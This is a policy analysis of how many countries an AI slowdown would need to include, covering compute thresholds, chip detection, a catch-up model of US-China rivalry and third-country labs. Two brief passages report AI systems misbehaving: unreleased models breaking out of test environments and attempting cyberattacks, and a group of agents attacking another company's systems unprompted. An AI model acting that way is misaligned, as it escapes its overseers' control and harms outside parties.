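# How many countries a lasting slowdown of frontier AI would need to include

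## What it means for an AI slowdown to leak

An AI slowdown is any deliberate restriction that slows the progress of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general models at a given time and the work of building their successors. A state that applies the restriction within its jurisdiction is a participant, and any other state is an outsider. The slowdown leaks if the restricted work continues or restarts in an outsider state.

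Slowdowns range from a paced schedule to a full halt. The leaders of the four biggest AI labs endorsed pacing in September 2026, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). Two months earlier, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They asked for the means to steer the pace and, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, did not call for a stop or a pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would halt progress towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, potentially for decades.

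A halt is harder to protect than a paced schedule. Under pacing, the participants keep advancing, so an outsider that starts behind can overtake them only by advancing faster. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) derives this in a formal model, in which a leader that advances more slowly than its follower's own research eventually loses the lead unless it finishes first. Under a halt, the limit is fixed, so unless something stops it, an outsider that makes steady progress, however slow, will eventually reach that limit.

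### What goes into a frontier model

A developer needs specialised chips, electricity to run them, data to train on, algorithms (the model designs and training methods) and skilled people. Governments that want to restrict the work have to control at least one of these, and most are hard to control. Data and algorithms are information, so anyone can copy them, and no inspector can prove that a country lacks a copy. Electricity is easy to meter, but heavy use around the clock doesn't prove that a site is developing AI, because smelters and large hospitals use power the same way.

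People are a more promising target because so few can do the work. Scher and colleagues estimate that thousands or tens of thousands have the relevant skills. But researchers move between countries, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) treats the automation of AI research as likely, which would make human experts less of a bottleneck.

Chips are the easiest input to AI development to count and locate. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* gives the standard reasons. Advanced training takes tens of thousands of chips, which nobody can buy or run unnoticed. Chips are physical goods, so a government can withhold them. Their number and performance can be measured, and very few companies can make them.

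AI chips are easier to spot when more of them sit in one place. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a facility with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 AI chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. A facility equivalent to 1,000 H100s has cooling units like those on a hotel or supermarket, and 100 chips fit inside a shipping container. Ownership records are also incomplete. The research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. Chips are still the easiest ingredient to count, but nobody has a complete list of them.

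### Counting computation

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on numbers such as 3.14. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes FLOP, which measures how much work a training run took, from FLOPS, or operations per second, which measures how fast the hardware can work.

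Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same computing power. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion operations per second, at a numerical precision common in AI training. Training compute then follows from a multiplication:

training compute = chips × operations per second × share of time in use × seconds

Assuming they do useful work 40% of the time, 10,000 H100-equivalents running for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The share of useful time is well below 100% because chips spend much of a run waiting for data or for each other.

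A compute threshold is a level of training compute above which rules forbid training or require it to be monitored. It is an imperfect proxy for capability, which nobody can measure reliably before a model exists. As algorithms improve, the same compute produces more capability, so the threshold has to come down. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposed limits above which training would be prohibited, and the highest is a thousand times the lowest. The table applies the formula, again at 40% use, to show how long clusters of different sizes would need to reach each limit.

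| Prohibited above | 1,000 H100-equivalents | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (Al Ramiah and colleagues) | 10 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP (two other proposals) | 80 years | 8 years | 10 months |

The lowest limit is strict even by the standards of 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from that year, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which the middle cluster could perform in about twelve days. The same arithmetic helps explain why the draft by Scher and colleagues also bans groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. Sixteen such chips would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

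### The leak condition

An outsider can leak if it can use enough chips for long enough to supply the training compute that the forbidden capability requires, and if it has the people and methods to do so. Koopmanschap and Barten start from a closely related condition, that capacity must be under control wherever there is enough of it to violate an agreement.

The condition concerns what an outsider is able to do. Many states could meet it but never try to break the slowdown, because they lack interest or money or because a larger neighbour pressures them not to. The condition therefore identifies the countries that anyone planning a slowdown has to consider, and presumably fewer would actually break it.

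The chips a developer "can use" include chips rented in another country and smuggled chips, as well as those it already owns. A developer also needs more compute than the final training run uses, because researchers need chips to test ideas along the way. An outsider that has to rediscover the leader's methods will need more compute than the table shows, while one that has copied them can skip many of the experiments.

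Whether a slowdown leaks depends on the absolute number of chips outside the restriction, as Scher and colleagues point out, and their share of the world total can mislead. If participants controlled 99% of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count, the remaining 1% would be about 200,000 chips. If each were as fast as an H100 and one developer could link them all together, that developer could pass even the 10²⁷ limit in under five months.

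### Why "how many countries?" needs more detail

The number of countries a slowdown needs depends on which capability its designers forbid, how long the slowdown must last and what chance of failure they will accept.

In the table, an outsider with 10,000 H100-equivalents would take eight years to reach the highest limit but three days to reach the lowest. A slowdown with a low limit therefore has to include countries that one with a high limit could leave out.

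An outsider with more time also needs fewer chips. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP within one year takes about 80,000 H100-equivalents, but reaching it over twenty years takes 4,000, even if chips and algorithms never improve. At the power draw that Koopmanschap and Barten use, the larger number needs an 80-megawatt site, which satellites would very likely find, and the smaller needs a 4-megawatt site, which they could easily miss.

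In practice, an outsider would buy more chips rather than run the same 4,000 for two decades. Gan assumes that installed compute doubles every six months, which means four times as much after one year and about a thousand times as much after five. Over twenty years, a state could also train a generation of engineers and try to build its own chip industry. Scher and colleagues guess that if the world decommissioned its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. On that guess, a country could finish rebuilding during a twenty-year halt, but not during a one-year slowdown.

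So pacing for one year requires dealing with the few outsiders that already have large clusters and experienced teams, while a twenty-year halt requires dealing with every country that could acquire them. Some plans fall in between, such as Plan A, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause for five years.

The tolerated chance of failure can change the number of countries needed as much as the other two factors. If, for illustration, each capable outsider has a 1% chance of leaking in any given year, independently of the rest, the chance of at least one leak among ten outsiders is about 10% over one year and 87% over twenty. With a single outsider, it is still 18% over twenty years. A government willing to accept a 10% risk could therefore leave all ten out of a one-year slowdown, but could not leave out even one for twenty years.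 The real probabilities are unknown, and leaks would surely not be independent, but small annual risks still accumulate this way.

The acceptable risk of a leak depends on how much harm the leak would do. Scher and colleagues think premature superintelligence could lead to human extinction, and conclude that an effective halt must extend to all countries. Someone who wants a year's delay so that hospitals and banks can repair their software might not mind a leak in the eleventh month. They would give very different numbers of countries, and both could be right for the slowdown they have in mind.

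### Developers, host states and supply states

States also matter for different reasons. A developer state is home to the firms and researchers that can build frontier models. A host state has many AI chips installed on its territory, whoever owns or uses them. A supply state is home to firms that make something essential for making advanced AI chips.

Each role affects a different part of the leak condition. Developer states have the people and the methods, host states have the chips that an outsider could use today, and supply states influence how many chips that outsider can get later. A country can be important in one role but not another. The Netherlands is an important supply state because its company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips, but no Dutch firm is among the leading AI developers. A country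 with many foreign-owned data centres and hardly any AI researchers of its own matters as a host.

Many more countries host AI chips than develop frontier models. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers found AI chips in public cloud regions in 33 countries, 24 of which had equipment suited to training. These regions are clusters of data centres from which providers rent out computing. The count leaves out private and government machines, and it does not show whether any one country has enough chips for a frontier model.

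Many countries supply something used to make chips. An article in Lawfare names Kazakhstan, the Philippines and South Africa among the sources of metals for chips, and France and Germany among the countries where production of wafers, specialised gases and similar inputs is concentrated. Most of these countries could not stop a determined buyer, who would go to another seller. A supply state has real power over outsiders at a chokepoint, a step in chip production controlled by so few firms that their governments can deny it to others.

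How much each role matters depends on how long the slowdown lasts. In a one-year slowdown, the chips already installed matter most, and cutting off new machines for chip factories would do little before the year was over. Over twenty years, today's chips wear out or become obsolete, so the states that decide who gets new chips matter far more.

### Jurisdiction beyond a country's borders

A participating country applies the restriction within its jurisdiction, which can extend beyond its territory. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) describes two relevant legal principles. The territorial principle allows a state to regulate what happens on its soil, and the nationality principle allows it to regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. A data centre in Brazil with an American operator could therefore fall under both Brazilian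 and American law.

To see how common this is, Richardson and colleagues collected public information on 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, a rough proxy for computing power. Chinese companies operated 8% of the projects and 5% of the value, probably an underestimate because public data on China is thin. The researchers stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, counted planned projects as well as finished ones, and could not identify an operator for 36% of the value. Still, the figures suggest that American participation alone could let the restriction cover a good part of the hardware in other countries.

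The United States may be able to give orders to a company that operates AI chips abroad without fully controlling those chips. The host government can make a competing claim, the company may comply slowly, and a state that wants the chips badly enough could seize the building. An American order is most effective where the host government agrees with it, or at least does not care.

Export law applies to goods and services, so a state can use it to forbid sales of chips or chip-making equipment to a country that has never agreed to a slowdown. Scher and colleagues rely on the same kind of power in their draft treaty, which directs export controls on AI chips and manufacturing equipment mainly at states that stay out. An outsider that lacks enough chips and has no other way to get them cannot meet the leak condition, whether or not it ever signs.

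## Why the United States and China would both have to take part

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated that if the United States halted frontier AI on its own, it might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China halted too, they thought the next country would catch up in a couple of years.

The estimate combines a guess about how far China is behind with a guess about how fast it would catch up once the leader stopped advancing. The first guess still looks sound. In 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed that the leading country was four to eight months ahead of its nearest rival. That range is also a judgement, because the true gap is hard to measure. Anyone can compare the test scores of released models, but the leading American companies also have unreleased ones. *How to Make an AI Deal With China*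 (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) mentions incidents in which powerful unreleased models broke out of their test environments and attempted cyberattacks. A halt would apply to those models too, so the relevant gap is probably wider than the public one, unless Chinese companies hold back just as much.

Estimates of how quickly a rival would catch a halted leader differ much more. The AI Futures Project expects it to take roughly 12 months, while Scher and colleagues estimate about six.

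### A follower that learns from the leader

The choice between six months and 12 depends on how much of China's progress comes from American work. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model that makes the connection explicit. Capability runs on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader starts at 0 and the follower slightly below. Each month the follower advances by

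own research + diffusion rate × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The follower's own research is the progress it could make in isolation. It speeds up as the follower gets more compute and as its models become more useful for research. Diffusion is the progress that comes from the leader's ideas, publications, models and staff. It is proportional to the gap between the two, since a follower that is far behind has more to copy, and it stops when the follower catches up.

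As a simplified case, suppose the follower is six steps behind and both countries move one step a month, so the lag is six months. The follower's own research supplies 0.2 of its monthly step and diffusion supplies 0.8, so diffusion closes about 13% of the gap each month. Then the leader halts. By the time the follower is three steps behind, diffusion supplies only 0.4 of a step a month, and the follower covers 0.6 in total. The first three steps take just under four months and the last three take more than eight, so the follower needs 12 months to make up a six-month lag. It would have needed six if its own research had supplied the whole monthly step.

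With constant own research, the general formula is

catch-up time = ln(1 + dG/a) / d

where G is the gap when the leader halts, d is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and a is the follower's own research per month. In Gan's full model own research accelerates, which changes the numbers a little. Diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start.

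Gan took a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project and calculated that both could hold only if diffusion were 81%. In the simplified version, a four-month lag with the same catch-up time would imply 94% diffusion, and an eight-month lag would imply 58%. Under the model, anyone who expects a six-month lag to take 12 months to close must also believe that China gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader, but the model is no evidence that 12 months is right, because that figure is an input.

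Gan also varied the share of diffusion while keeping the lag at six months. The last column of the table applies Gan's formula for a leader that slows down rather than halting. At full speed, that leader puts 50% of its compute into research.

| Follower's initial progress that comes from diffusion | Follower's own research speed (leader = 1) | Catch-up time after a halt | Compute the leader must put into research to stay ahead |
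|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months | 0.9% |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months | 4% |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months | 9% |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 months | 25% |
| None, but with the leader's compute | 1.00 | 4.4 months | 50% |

Scher and colleagues' figure of six months applies to a follower that keeps pace entirely through its own work. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months, because it repeats the leader's last six months of research with more compute than the leader had at the time. That case leaves out diffusion, so the follower would be faster still if it could also copy the leader.

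The 12-month case looks optimistic. In the model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a speed of 0.13 is what the leader would achieve with 1.7% of its compute. Chinese companies train large models of their own, so they probably get more than that from their research. If they get two or three times as much, the catch-up time falls to about eight or nine months.

A leading country that pauses could be overtaken and still win the race. Gan calculated what would happen in the 12-month case if the leader halted for three years while the follower raced. The follower would pass the leader after a year, but it would then have nobody to copy and would continue at its own slow pace. The leader, restarting after 36 months with far more compute, would reach the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. That might reassure a government that mainly fears losing the race, provided its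 rival could do little with a temporary lead. But the frontier would start advancing again after 12 months, so the slowdown would have failed to hold it in place.

### Whether slowing the United States also slows China

If Chinese companies mostly follow American ones, the United States could slow both countries by restraining itself. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project made this argument in a July 2026 interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules, because Chinese progress largely builds on American progress.

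Gan's equation supports the argument up to a point. When a leader slows to a steady pace that is still faster than the follower's own research, the gap shrinks until the follower is moving at the leader's speed. In the simplified case above, suppose the United States drops from one step a month to half a step. China gains ground and then settles 2.25 steps behind, also moving at half a step a month. The American slowdown has halved the speed of both countries without any agreement from China. But it has also left the United States with a smaller lead, so if it later halted completely, China would catch up in about seven months rather than 12.

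How far the United States could slow down alone and still stay ahead depends on China's own research, as the last column of the table shows. The United States could cut research to under 1% of its compute if China mostly copied American work, but it could not slow down at all if China had as much compute and needed nothing from the United States.

In Gan's scenario, a catastrophe is less likely if the leader moves somewhat faster than the slowest pace that keeps its lead. The chance of a catastrophe somewhere in the world is 72% if the leader puts 0.85% of its compute into research and 57% if it puts in 2.5%, because a slower leader gives an unrestrained follower more time to reach dangerous capabilities. All these percentages depend on the assumption that a single country developing at full speed has a 75% chance of causing a catastrophe, so the comparisons between them are more useful than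 the percentages themselves.

The most concrete sign that China draws on American work is distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this with OpenAI's models. Even if the accusation is true, it doesn't show how much of DeepSeek's progress, or China's as a whole, came from copying, so it can't confirm a figure like 81%.

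Distillation would also eventually stop helping a follower during a halt. A follower can use a frozen model's answers to approach that model, but copying alone is unlikely to take it much further. That fits Gan's assumption that diffusion ends when the two countries are level. However, a Chinese company that stole the files of the best American model could close the gap overnight, which no formula with gradual diffusion would describe.

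The main objection to Kokotajlo's argument is that China can replace what it now copies with its own research. Unlike copying, that research does not yield less as the gap closes, and it grows with the number of chips that Chinese companies can buy or that China's chip industry can make. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has written that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute, and it wants them to protect that lead. Vagle (2026) argues in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* that people who expect an American slowdown to hand China victory misread Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to a Soviet missile lead that Americans feared in the late 1950s but that did not exist. If Chinese developers are as short of compute as this suggests, the United States has more room to slow down alone than its companies usually admit.

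The United States could also try to widen that room. Starting from the 12-month case, Gan estimates the effect of three measures:

- Halving the rate of diffusion, for example through better security at American labs, adds 2.9 months.
- Cutting the speed of China's own research by a quarter adds 1.5 months.
- Halving the growth of China's research capacity, which is roughly what chip restrictions aim at, adds 1.3 months.

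Gan did not model what these measures would cost or whether they are feasible. Any of them would help a one-year slowdown, but a government that wanted a slowdown of five or ten years could not achieve it by adding a few months at a time.

### If only China stopped

A Chinese halt without an American one would achieve very little. In Gan's equation, ideas flow only from the leader to the follower, so the American frontier would advance as before. In reality, American developers learn something from Chinese publications and openly released models. Losing that would surely slow them much less than an American halt would slow Chinese developers, since the leader has less to copy.

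In Gan's model, a pause by the United States alone lowers the chance of a catastrophe much more than a stop by China alone. The chance is 80% when both countries race. If China stopped and the United States carried on, it would fall only to 75%, the model's estimate for a single country at full speed. If the United States pauses for 12 months, with safety research continuing and China still racing, it falls to 29%.

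China's participation adds little in the first year. If both countries pause for 12 months, the chance of a catastrophe is 27%, only slightly lower than if the United States pauses alone. But the United States cannot pause alone for more than 12 months without letting China overtake it, whereas the two countries can continue together. The chance of a catastrophe then falls to 7% after a 24-month pause and 2.3% after 36 months. In this model, a slowdown requires the United States, and it can last longer than about a year only if China also takes part.

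These results depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to reach the top of the scale ends the danger from the other, for example by stepping in to prevent an accident. Without that assumption, the chance of a catastrophe is 99% in a race, 94% after a 12-month American pause and 79% after a 24-month joint pause, because China eventually completes its development with weaker safety research. If China adopted half of the safety progress made in the United States, the chance after a 12-month American pause would fall from 94% to 47%. A government that doubts the assumption therefore has a reason to share safety research with China even if China refuses to slow down.

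A Chinese halt might still matter politically, because American companies could no longer argue that slowing down would let China take the lead. They would still be racing each other, however.

### How long a joint pause could hold

Even if both countries agreed to pause, each would have to worry that the other was continuing in secret. Gan shows that this problem gets worse the longer the pause lasts, because both countries stop improving their models but keep installing chips, so a secret project that starts later has more of them to work with. If the leader keeps to the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up if it cheats from the start, 8.6 months if it waits a year, and 5.7 months if it waits two years. Two years into the pause, the leader therefore has about half as long to notice and respond, even though the visible gap between the countries is the same.

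To find out when an agreement would break down, Gan assigns a value to each outcome. A pause that both countries respect is worth 2.5 to each of them, an open race is worth 1.0 to each, and a secret advance that succeeds is worth 3.2 to the country that cheats. If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it restarts its own development and both countries end up in the race. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of discovery reaches 32%, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5.

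As the catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have to work harder to have that 32% chance in time. Each country gains 1.5 from pausing rather than racing, so neither will spend more than that on monitoring. At the monitoring cost Gan assumes, 1.5 is just enough when the catch-up time is 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level in month 18.9, and from then on both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections.

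The table shows how far that date moves when one assumption changes.

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both countries carry out the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader's time to respond also shrinks as compute grows | 12.4 |
| A country needs two months to restart development | 10.9 |
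| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 61% of the follower's progress, not 81% | 8.0 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% | 2.5 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Shared safety research makes the pause more valuable, so cheating is less tempting and both countries will pay for more monitoring. The think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, and of the changes in the table, cheaper monitoring gains the most time. Kokotajlo has a different remedy for the growing stock of chips. If the deal collapses, both sides would destroy the data centres they built after signing it.

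Month 18.9 is too uncertain to plan around because the 12-month catch-up time, the growth of compute, the cost of monitoring and the values assigned to the outcomes are all assumptions. Gan writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and on strategic control. When Gan replaces the risks in this example with the much higher ones from the 75% scenario, the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would not restart even if it caught the follower cheating, so its threat to restart would not deter the follower.

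Deterrence is also a weaker standard than many people would want from an agreement about catastrophic risk. If the chance of discovery is 32%, a country that cheats anyway goes undetected 68% of the time. In Gan's example, even with the most monitoring that both countries would pay for at the start of the pause, a country that cheats has a slightly better than even chance of going undetected. Governments that will not tolerate a secret project would need to value the pause far more highly than Gan assumes, or find a much cheaper way to inspect data centres.

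The trend is more reliable than the date. As long as both countries keep adding chips during a pause, each has less and less time to react to cheating by the other.

### Where the two governments stand

The idea of pacing reached both governments in September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for it in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He did so because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked another company's systems without anyone asking them to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that democracies then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk later endorsed the essay.

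Neither government welcomed the idea. China's foreign ministry called it "fearmongering" (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). Leicht said that President Trump had indicated no interest and that Congress seemed unlikely to act in time. Singer attributes China's response to its rivalry with the United States, and thinks China may change its position as Chinese companies see more signs of danger in their own models.

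Relations warmed somewhat after that. Trump and President Xi Jinping met in late September and agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They met again in Shenzhen on November 19, and BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

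A safety channel and a promise about military decisions do not slow frontier AI, because companies in both countries can still train whatever they like. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump also opposed global rules for AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Xi's position sounds closer to a slowdown than Trump's, but coordination on safety might not include one, and China had dismissed pacing two months earlier. The United States had tightened restrictions on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists those controls among the disputes the leaders left unresolved.

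On December 6, Amodei wrote that the United States should pause only as part of a global pause that includes China. The pause would also have to be verifiable, according to Betz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026) reported that Amodei called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try", and thought a global pause could give safety researchers at least an extra year or two.

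Amodei's condition applies to a pause. The September essay asks democracies to pace their companies whether or not China joins, and it states that pacing doesn't mean halting training. Gan's model gives some support for treating the two differently, because in it a leader that halts eventually loses its lead, while one that only slows down can keep it. The condition is also convenient for Anthropic, which would bear much of the cost of an American pause. The company has adopted only modest measures so far. It now waits 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one, less than a tenth of a six-month lead.

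Amodei considers another outcome more realistic than a pause. Advanced democracies would regulate their own companies and use security measures and export controls to hold China back, while China would limit its own AI because the Communist Party sees the technology as a threat to its rule. EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) also lists limits on distillation among the measures. China would then slow down without signing an agreement, but nobody could enforce a limit it had set for itself. The Party might also welcome AI that strengthens its army, even if it worries about AI that threatens its control over society.

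### What might bring China into an agreement

Goldstein and Salib, writing in October, expect China to reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Gan's example suggests that a deal locking in the American lead would be fragile even if China signed it. The example gives each country half of the control over the future, whether they cooperate or race. If the follower expects only 45%, it has less to gain from cooperating and more to gain from cheating, and the last month in which the pause can hold falls from 18.9 to 10.8. With an expected share of 40%, it falls to 2.9.

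Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to threaten China with throttling to get a mutual deal. The obvious target is the supply of chips and chipmaking machines. In Gan's 12-month case, such restrictions would gain only a month or two if the United States imposed them and then paused alone. They could be more useful as a threat, because Chinese leaders also care about growth, industry and the army, all of which depend on chips.

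A threat of this kind works only if the United States would withdraw it in return for an agreement. That conflicts with the other use of export controls, keeping China behind for as long as possible. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, describes American policy as standing between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of controls on chips and compute, and predicts a middle course. That could weaken both uses. Loose enforcement lets China build up its own research, and if Beijing believes the controls will stay whatever it does, it has no reason to offer anything for their removal.

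The threat also weakens as China becomes able to make its own chips. The United States has the most bargaining power while Chinese developers still depend on foreign hardware, but that is also when it can slow down alone with the least risk and least needs a deal.

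## Which countries could reach the frontier if the United States and China stopped

If the United States and China agreed to stop, a third country could still reach the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that the next country would catch up in "a couple of years", but they show no calculation. They cite only the country section of *AI Trends*, a web page where Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, charts how the best models from each country score.

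Charts like these can show how far behind a country is and, with enough history, how long ago the United States had a model as good as today's best French one. But they can't show how fast France would advance once the countries ahead of it had stopped, so Scher and colleagues must have relied on judgement for that. They also say it is unclear how long it would take to get from the present frontier to superintelligence.

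Developers in other countries have released much stronger models since that estimate.

### France

The French contender is Mistral, a Paris company that published its Large 4 model in October 2026. The model has about a trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and uses 49 billion of them at a time. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that Mistral trained it from scratch in roughly two months, on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. If each chip is as fast as about 2.5 H100s and spends 40% of its time on useful work, the training used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

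Mistral's training compute is a fiftieth of the highest limit that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, but twice the 10²⁵ limit and 20 times the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. France would not need a couple of years to exceed the treaty's limit, because Mistral already has.

Mistral is much further from the frontier in capability. Its Large 4 model scores 26 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026). The top score in November was 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* page. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index in October, the best Chinese models with published weights scored 32. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model whose developer had not yet published its weights, scored 46.

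Mistral describes Large 4 as the best open-weight model for coding. It reports scores of 19.7% for Large 4 and 19.3% for China's DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a software project would accept a model's changes. Artificial Analysis ran the same test with its own software and measured 28% for a version of that DeepSeek model and 46% for Claude Opus 5.5. Mistral's lead therefore depends on who runs the test and which version of the DeepSeek model they use.

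Mistral used to be closer to the frontier. The first Mistral Large, from February 2024, ranked third of 43 models at its release, and Epoch AI's *Mistral Large* page puts it level with the version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released eight months earlier. By November 2024 its successor ranked 11th of 93, according to Epoch AI's *Mistral Large 2 (Nov 2024)* page. Mistral has kept building bigger models, but the leading companies have advanced faster.

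Mistral depends on American chips but not on American cloud companies, at least for training. The Dutch company ASML became its largest shareholder in 2025, and Nvidia and several American venture funds have also invested.

### South Korea

South Korea has several serious AI labs, and its best result came from one of the smallest, Motif Technologies, a start-up with about 30 developers. 서 (2026) reported in *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입* that a preview of the company's Motif 3 model scored 44 on the index in July 2026, level with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model was among the strongest open-weight models when Artificial Analysis tested it in April, so on this measure Motif was about three months behind a leading Chinese company.

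Motif's finished model scored 47 in August. That placed it tenth in the world and first among models from outside the United States and China, according to Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*. Motif reached that score in about five months, using some 700 chips from the state. Even if every chip had spent all five months on the final training run, the run would have used about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the estimate for Mistral.

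Motif estimates that it is three to five months behind the world's leading models, but the gap is probably larger. Its score of 47 comes from an older version of the index. The October version bases 60% of the score on tests with private questions or answers, and the best open-weight model fell from 3 points behind the leader to 12. Companies can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so Motif might also fall further behind on the new version. For the same reason, comparing Motif's 47 with Mistral's 26 doesn't show that South Korea is far ahead of France.

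If Motif is about three months behind China, and China is four to eight months behind the United States, then South Korea is seven to 11 months behind the frontier. A year or more seems a safer guess, because tests may understate the gap and American companies may have better models they haven't released.

*Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts the budget of the Korean government's national model contest at about $350 million, a small fraction of what American labs spend. In the first round, the government rented roughly 3,000 H100-equivalents for three of the five teams.

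South Korea's next project is ten times as expensive. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that the government plans to invest 4.7 trillion won, most of it in 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. If each chip counts as four H100s, a cautious estimate, the cluster could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about two years. South Korea could then pass every limit in the first section's table without help from another country, provided the chips arrive. The chips are American, so a halt that began before they were shipped could prevent their delivery.

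Korea faces obstacles besides money. In August the government dropped Motif from the contest despite its score, because the judges gave more weight to usability and other criteria. By late September the government was reconsidering the contest. Lee (2026), in *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reported continuing doubt about how to divide work between the old project and the new one, which is due to start in March 2027.

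### Britain, Canada, Israel, Japan and the Emirates

Two Korean models, Motif 3 and Upstage's Solar Pro 4, had the highest scores in August of any tested models from outside the United States and China, according to mt.co.kr's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026). Solar Pro 4 scored 42.

Britain differs from the other countries because some of the world's best developers work there. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, makes the Gemini models, and Gemini 4 Argon scored 50 on the October index. But its parent company, Alphabet, is American, so an American halt could bind it too, and most analysts count its models as American. If Britain stayed outside a halt, it would have few of the chips, but many of the people would already be there and could join a new employer in London.

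Canada's main developer is Cohere. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) describes Cohere's Command A+ models as systems that companies can run privately to keep sensitive data in-house. Selling such systems doesn't require a frontier model. Cohere's investors include the American chip companies Nvidia and AMD.

The United Arab Emirates has the Falcon models, which Axios says focus on reasoning, smaller devices and Arabic. Training the largest early version, Falcon 180B, took nearly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP on Amazon's cloud in 2023. *State of the AI Model Landscape*, Conffab's summary of a conference talk on the Artificial Analysis index, still lists the Emirates, France and South Korea as the notable contributors after the United States and China. The chips going into Gulf data centres may matter more than Falcon does.

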